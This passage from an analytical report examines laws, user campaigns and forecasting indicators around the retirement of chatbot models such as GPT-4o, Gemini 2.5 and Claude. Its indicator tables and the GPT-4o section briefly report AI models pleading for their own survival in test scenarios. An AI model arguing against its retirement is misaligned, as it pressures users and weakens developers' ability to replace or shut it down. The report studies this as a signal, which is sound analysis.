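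Developers may have a better claim over the short notice for the last GPT-4o versions. OpenAI's specific, written six-month minimum is easier to enforce than a remark in a livestream, at least if a business can show that it relied on the period and lost money. The likely remedy would be compensation for the costs of a rushed move, or a few more months of service.

The #Keep4o Community also argues that removing and rerouting GPT-4o discriminated against disabled users under the Americans with Disabilities Act. It cites a survey in which 55% of the respondents who benefited most from the model as an accessibility aid lost support during rerouting, compared with 35% of the others. But the respondents chose to take part and reported their own losses. The Act also doesn't generally require a business to stock special goods for disabled customers, and federal courts in California have been reluctant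 to apply its rules for businesses to services with no connection to a physical place. A claim that OpenAI should make its current models more accessible would have a better chance than a demand for an old one.

European consumers have a right that fits model retirement more closely. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital services, a company must tell customers before it makes a service worse in more than a minor way, and they may then cancel without charge within 30 days. They lose this right to cancel if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost. A European subscriber could therefore argue that losing GPT-4o entitled them to cancel and get a refund for the unused period. A court would judge the loss objectively, and might call it minor because ChatGPT could still answer questions and hold a conversation.

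That directive gives a developer a small incentive to keep a legacy model, since keeping it prevents these cancellations. But monthly subscribers can already leave at the end of the month, so the developer would lose at most a few weeks' fees per person. The incentive would be larger if many people paid for a year in advance.

Data rights help people keep more of their history when they leave a service, but neither European privacy law nor the Chinese measures give them the model's weights. European law lets users obtain the personal data they gave a company in a format that another service can read. This clearly covers their own messages but less clearly covers the model's replies, which someone rebuilding a companion needs just as much. The Chinese measures go further by expressly requiring a way to copy chat records, though a company may do little under such a rule, as Doubao's screenshots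 and message-by-message selection show.

### Proposals for a duty of continuity

A duty of continuity would require a developer to keep a model available or let someone else do so. The closest campaign with political weight is Stop Killing Games, a European citizens' initiative that gathered more than a million signatures for a rule requiring publishers to leave video games playable after they stop supporting them. The European Commission must reply to an initiative with that many signatures, but it doesn't have to propose a law.

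The comparison only partly helps devoted users. A publisher can often meet the demand by releasing server software for an old game. An AI developer would have to release a model's weights or pay indefinitely for the chips to run it, and would worry about the harm an unsupported model could do. Regulators trying to reduce emotional dependence would also be unlikely to order a company to continue it.

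More modest proposals fit better with what regulators already want. Chen Yu, a researcher at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give people ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. A law could require this without making platforms keep old models in service. It might also set a fixed notice period, which the Chinese measures don't; Doubao apparently gave users twelve days.

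A duty to provide continuity is harder to enforce in bankruptcy, because there may be no company left to carry it out. 凤凰网 reported that Disney was preparing to offer $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Users could still export their data if the service closed, but the company hadn't promised that their characters would continue anywhere else. Users who had spent years talking to those characters had no special claim on the sale. A legislature could give them one by requiring companies to deposit their models with a trustee in advance, though someone would still have to pay to run the models.

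### How likely these legal outcomes are

There is about a 90% chance that, at the end of 2029, binding rules in at least two of the United States, the European Union and China will do more to limit emotional dependence on AI, or make companies pay for its harms, than to help users keep a model. China's rules already do, and the American lawsuits and state laws point the same way. The EU has banned AI that manipulates people into significant harm since February 2025, and Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's owner €5 million that year. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, describes China as only the latest jurisdiction to act on harms from chatbots. This direction would probably change only if a court struck down several of these rules, or if voters came to care more about lost companions than about children's safety.

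There is about a 3% chance that any country or US state will grant users a right to continued access by the end of the 2020s. To count, a statute or binding court ruling would have to let ordinary users keep using a particular model, on the developer's servers or someone else's, for at least a year after the developer wanted to retire it. No legislature appears close to this, and courts dislike ordering a company to run a complex service that the court would have to supervise.

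It is much more likely, at about 35%, that at least one country or US state will require companies by law to give at least 30 days' notice before withdrawing a consumer chatbot model or companion. Such a rule would cost companies little and suit regulators who worry about users suddenly losing a chatbot. It would also guarantee devoted users a month to organise, save their chats or cancel.

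## Early signs that users are gaining control

Devoted users could gain influence over a developer for months before anyone outside the company noticed, whereas a new law on notice periods would pass in public. The ten indicators below could reveal this influence sooner. They are listed from most to least informative, and the warning levels are judgements.

| Indicator | Who publishes it | Latest reading | Warning level |
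|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cancellations after a retirement | Nobody; developers hold the data | Unknown | 20% of the model's paying users within 90 days, beyond ordinary cancellations |
| Retirements reversed for subscribers after protest | Developers, in release notes and lists of dates | One clear case in 2025, none known in 2026 | Two clear cases within 12 months |
| Paying users who choose a legacy model | Developers, rarely | 0.1% of all ChatGPT users in January 2026 | 5% of paying users, three months after the default changes |
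| Safety changes withdrawn after complaints | Developers and the press | No known case involving emotional dependence at a leading developer | One such safeguard weakened within 90 days of a protest and not replaced |
| Risk statements in stock-market filings | Companies that are listed or about to list | Anthropic mentions customers who built work around retired models | A figure for consumer revenue lost through a retirement |
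| Funds and staff of user organisations | The organisations, in accounts and tax filings | No known dues or paid staff at #keep4o | $500,000 a year and three paid staff, for a year |
| Consumer and advertising share of revenue | Developers, in filings and statements | Just under half at OpenAI in August 2026, including about 2.5% from advertising | Subscriptions alone above 60% for a year |
| Unprompted self-advocacy in tests | Developers and outside testers | Pleas in fictional scenarios | Appeals to 5% of simulated users who aren't upset, in two successive models |
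| Companionship's share of open-model use | OpenRouter, occasionally | Role-play was about half of open-model traffic in late 2025 | A quarter of role-play on models replaced more than a year earlier |
| Companion apps' share of consumer AI spending | Nobody reliably; a few companies publish accounts | Talkie alone earned about 0.2% of what OpenAI earned from consumers | 5% |

Devoted users would have to supply 20% of OpenAI's consumer revenue to threaten the company seriously. The warning level for legacy models is set at 5%, which leaves time to see whether the group is growing. For open models, use is a warning sign only if people stay loyal to old weights, because someone who role-plays on whichever model is newest puts no pressure on anyone.

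### Which retirement dates moved

Counting reversals requires knowing which announced retirement dates companies kept. The next table covers 28 dated retirements of text models between January 2025 and early December 2026, but the list is not complete. Models that a company retired on the same day under one notice count as one retirement.

| Service | Retirements checked | Dates moved | What changed |
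|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 10 | 0 | |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 0 | |
| Anthropic's API | 9 | 1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, six days later |
| Google's Gemini services | 7 | 2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 116 days later; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, 167 days later |

All three changes gave users more time, and the companies give no reason for any of them in their lists of retirement dates. In October 2025 Anthropic listed both 22 and 29 October as the retirement date of Sonnet 3.5, and it now lists 28 October.

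Google moved its dates much further. In June 2025 Google's *Model versions* gave 5 February 2026 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 17 June 2026 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. A developer who posted *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date* had been told 31 March for the 2.0 models and then saw 1 June, the day Google did shut them down. In April 2026 Google put the 2.5 models back to 16 October. On 18 September it said they were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". The notice came 45 days later. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began sending their requests to newer models on 1 December. (The June date applied to Google's cloud platform and the December one to its separate service for developers, so 167 days is approximate.)

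The table omits two other reversals, the only ones for which a company cited what users had said. In August 2025, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, which had no announced retirement date to move. OpenAI also planned to end Standard Voice, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, on 9 September 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* reported that OpenAI cancelled the plan that day. In a statement copied into the forum thread *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, the company said it had heard that the voice was "special to many". The two reversals came within five weeks of each other, and no clear case has followed in more than a year.

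Some withdrawals have no date to compare. When Google deprecated Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it was already sending their requests to newer models. It had released 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier. A user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* said Google had silently done the same to a preview model in 2025.

The record probably misses some changes, because companies usually overwrite an old date when they set a new one. It can also suggest changes that never happened. In August 2026 OpenAI listed a speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, as already shut down in July, but by November it listed the same version as available until January 2027. The *Deprecation notice* thread pointed out that an old GPT-4 preview was still listed with an October shutdown date months after it had gone. Google's two services also gave different dates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite,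 according to a customer in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*.

The earliest date a model might be retired is easy to mistake for the planned date. Anthropic said it would not retire Claude Haiku 3 before 7 March 2025, and retired it 13 months after that. Haiku 3 was a small, cheap model with no known user campaign to keep it. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* says most of its models have been deprecated about a year after release, so a longer life is notable, but it isn't evidence of user pressure.

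### Telling devotion from migration trouble

Businesses often get more time because moving their software is slow. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. According to the tracker *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, it set 31 March 2026 as the end date for standard GPT-4o deployments and moved the date for other deployment types to 1 October. In September 2025, OpenAI gave users of its GPT-4o voice previews six months' notice but kept the models running for nearly eight months.

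The longest delay was for Google's text-embedding-004, a model that nobody talks to. It turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search the text. In July 2025 Google planned to retire the model that November, but by May 2026 it had moved the date on its cloud platform to April 2027, more than 16 months later. A company may have to reprocess its whole archive when it changes embedding models, which is a good reason for a long delay and is unrelated to users' affection for a model.

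A reversal counts as a clear case of devotion here if it meets three conditions:

- The company changed its plan after users protested.
- Ordinary subscribers benefited, and not only businesses or developers.
- The company didn't give the same reprieve to less-loved models on the same schedule.

The return of GPT-4o fails the last condition, because OpenAI also restored o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In January 2026 OpenAI also gave two reasons for the return: some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation", and they preferred the model. The only clear case in the indicator table is OpenAI's decision to keep Standard Voice, which is a voice rather than a chat model. That case meets all three conditions, although the comparison with less-loved products is untested because nothing else was due to end at the same time.

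The delay to Gemini 2.5's shutdown is not good evidence that users are gaining control. Google postponed the shutdown of 2.5 Pro together with that of the cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite. The best-known plea also came after the delay, since c-endo's thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* already gives 16 October as the shutdown date. In that thread, a Google employee explained that the company was restricting the 2.5 models to existing users to keep enough capacity. One user begged Google to save "our beloved highly intellectual Gemini 2.5 Pro". Another, who had subscribed only for that model, noticed that Google had removed the shutdown date from its list and praised the company as "still consumer friendly". Google's November announcement showed that the removal was not a victory for users.

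The complaints also help distinguish devotion from migration trouble, because people with migration trouble will usually accept a replacement that works, while devoted users often reject a successor that does better on every test. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a developer reports that OpenAI's older voice model got 98% to 100% of test voice commands right, while one successor managed about 75% and another at most 20%. If OpenAI released a model that scored 99%, this developer would have little left to complain about.

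Some complaints combine practical need with attachment to a model. *Please reconsider the deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro API* describes writing a horror game with the model as "primary creative partner". The writer reported that other models misread the plot and couldn't match the vocabulary and tension of the writing, and that the coming shutdown caused anxiety every day. The half-finished script is a practical problem, but the wish for one model's voice could outlast it, so the most informative question to ask such a person is whether they would still want the old model after finishing the project.

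### Testing the indicators on GPT-4o

Before August 2025, outsiders could read only half of the indicators, and most of those showed no sign of a reversal. OpenAI had just removed GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July, as planned, despite the developers' protests described in VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*. In April, it had changed GPT-4o's behaviour to remove flattery that many users liked. No organised group had funds, and the tests in which a model argued for its survival involved Claude. Only the consumer share of revenue, about 75% at the last reading, was above its warning level, but it had been that high for some time, so it was not a sign of the August reversal in particular.

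Users' devotion to particular models was easier to see than their influence. A petition to keep GPT-4o had been running since April. Platformer reported that less than two weeks before the backlash over GPT-5, people held a funeral for a retired Claude model and ended it with a mock ritual to resurrect the model. OpenAI seems to have underestimated such signs. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) reported that Turley was surprised by the "level of attachment" to GPT-4o and called its removal, at least without an interim period, "a miss".

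The indicators would therefore have missed the August reversal. This matters less than it seems, because they are meant to detect lasting constraints and the reversal was a concession. Concessions depend more than lasting constraints do on the circumstances of a particular model's retirement, and those that helped the protesters in August became visible only after OpenAI had removed the model.

The indicators do better on the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026. OpenAI's 0.1% figure was public beforehand, and even the earlier guess of 2% among people who could select GPT-4o was well below the warning level. Users had failed to get rid of the safety router in the five months since its introduction. #keep4o had no known funding, and consumers' share of revenue had fallen to 60%. Each of these suggested that OpenAI would go ahead with the retirement.

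A forecaster who simply counted reversals would have wrongly expected OpenAI to give way again in February, because it had done so twice the previous late summer and autumn. The three conditions reduce the count from two to one, which is below the warning level. But they were chosen after the February result was known, so they were bound to fit it. Fairer tests are coming in January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down the last versions of GPT-4o and Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5.

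### What only developers know

The most useful missing number is how many people cancel because a company retired their model. A developer could estimate it as

extra cancellations = N × (m − o)

where N is the number of paying users who regularly chose the model, m is the share of them who cancel within 90 days of its retirement, and o is the share of similar subscribers who used other models and cancelled in the same period. If N is 100,000, m is 12% and o is 4%, the retirement cost the company 8,000 subscribers, or $1.92 million a year at $20 a month. Subtracting o matters because some people would have left anyway. The comparison group should have subscribed for about as long and used the service about as much, since new and occasional subscribers cancel more often.

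For legacy models, a developer would have to publish the number of paying users who could select the model, the number who did so at least once a week, and the share of their messages that the model actually answered. It would need to report these figures before and after each change of default, with business accounts listed separately. Without such detail, others add their own assumptions. Context Studios' *Farewell, GPT-4o*, for example, turned OpenAI's 0.1% into a share of "daily users".

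Two other measurements require access to private conversations or internal records. A developer could search a sample of ordinary chats for unprompted appeals against retirement and publish the rate without releasing the chats. Whenever it loosened a safeguard, it could also state whether complaints had prompted the change and what its own tests had predicted. Outsiders can see that a safeguard is gone, but they can seldom tell whether the company gave in to pressure or made a correction it would have made anyway.

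Companies have a good reason to keep most of this private. If they published cancellation figures, campaigners would learn how much leverage they had, and a high figure would encourage the next campaign. A company that listed on the stock market might have to disclose its total number of subscribers, but probably not how many it lost over one model.

A reliable history of retirement dates would be much easier to get. Developers could leave each superseded date on the page and say why it changed. Even if they don't, anyone with API access can now build part of the record, because OpenAI's list of models includes an optional shutdown date that software can read. A program that saved the list every day would record each change, though it wouldn't cover ChatGPT.

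### How much each sign should change a forecast

These signs can also be ranked with the odds calculation applied earlier to roon's argument. Suppose that two clear reversals in a year would appear in 50% of cases where users were close to winning and 10% of cases where they weren't. Seeing them should multiply the odds by 50/10, or 5. A forecaster who had put the chance of a constraint at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, would raise that to odds of 5 to 19, or about 21%. The multipliers below are rough judgements of this kind.

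| Warning | Multiply the odds by | Likely lead time | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cancellations | 6 | 3 to 12 months | A price rise or a rival's launch in the same weeks |
| Reversed retirements | 5 | 6 to 18 months | A replacement that wasn't ready |
| Use of legacy models | 4 | 3 to 12 months | Habit, or faults in the new default |
| Withdrawn safety changes | 3 | Up to 6 months | A filter that had blocked harmless requests |
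| Risk statements | 2.5 | 6 to 18 months | Lawyers listing every conceivable risk |
| Funds and staff | 2 | 1 to 3 years | A grant for digital rights in general |
| Consumer revenue | 1.5 | 1 to 2 years | Growth among people with no favourite model |
| Self-advocacy | 1.5 | 6 to 24 months | A test that invites the model to plead |
| Old open models | 1.2 | 1 to 2 years | Games, and long chats that inflate token counts |
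| Companion spending | 1.2 | 2 years or more | Totals that include education or general assistants |

Cancellations rank above reversals because they measure users' leverage directly, while a company may reverse a decision for reasons it doesn't disclose. Self-advocacy and loyalty to old open models rank low because each can also work against devoted users. Companion spending also ranks low because it gives those users little influence over leading developers.

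Warnings that share a cause should not be counted as independent. If retiring a model drove away many subscribers, that one episode could show up as heavy use of the legacy model beforehand, cancellations afterwards and a drop in subscribers in the next filing. Multiplying the odds by 6, 4 and 2.5 for these signs would raise a 5% forecast to 76%, which is far too much for what may be a single event. Using the largest multiplier and adding a little for the rest is safer.

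The absence of a warning is also evidence, though weaker. In the example above, a year without two clear reversals would occur in 50% of the cases where users were close to winning and 90% of the others. Such a year should therefore multiply the odds by 0.56, lowering a forecast of 5% to just under 3%. This applies only to indicators that outsiders can observe. If developers say nothing about cancellations, the forecast should stay the same, because they would probably say nothing in either case.
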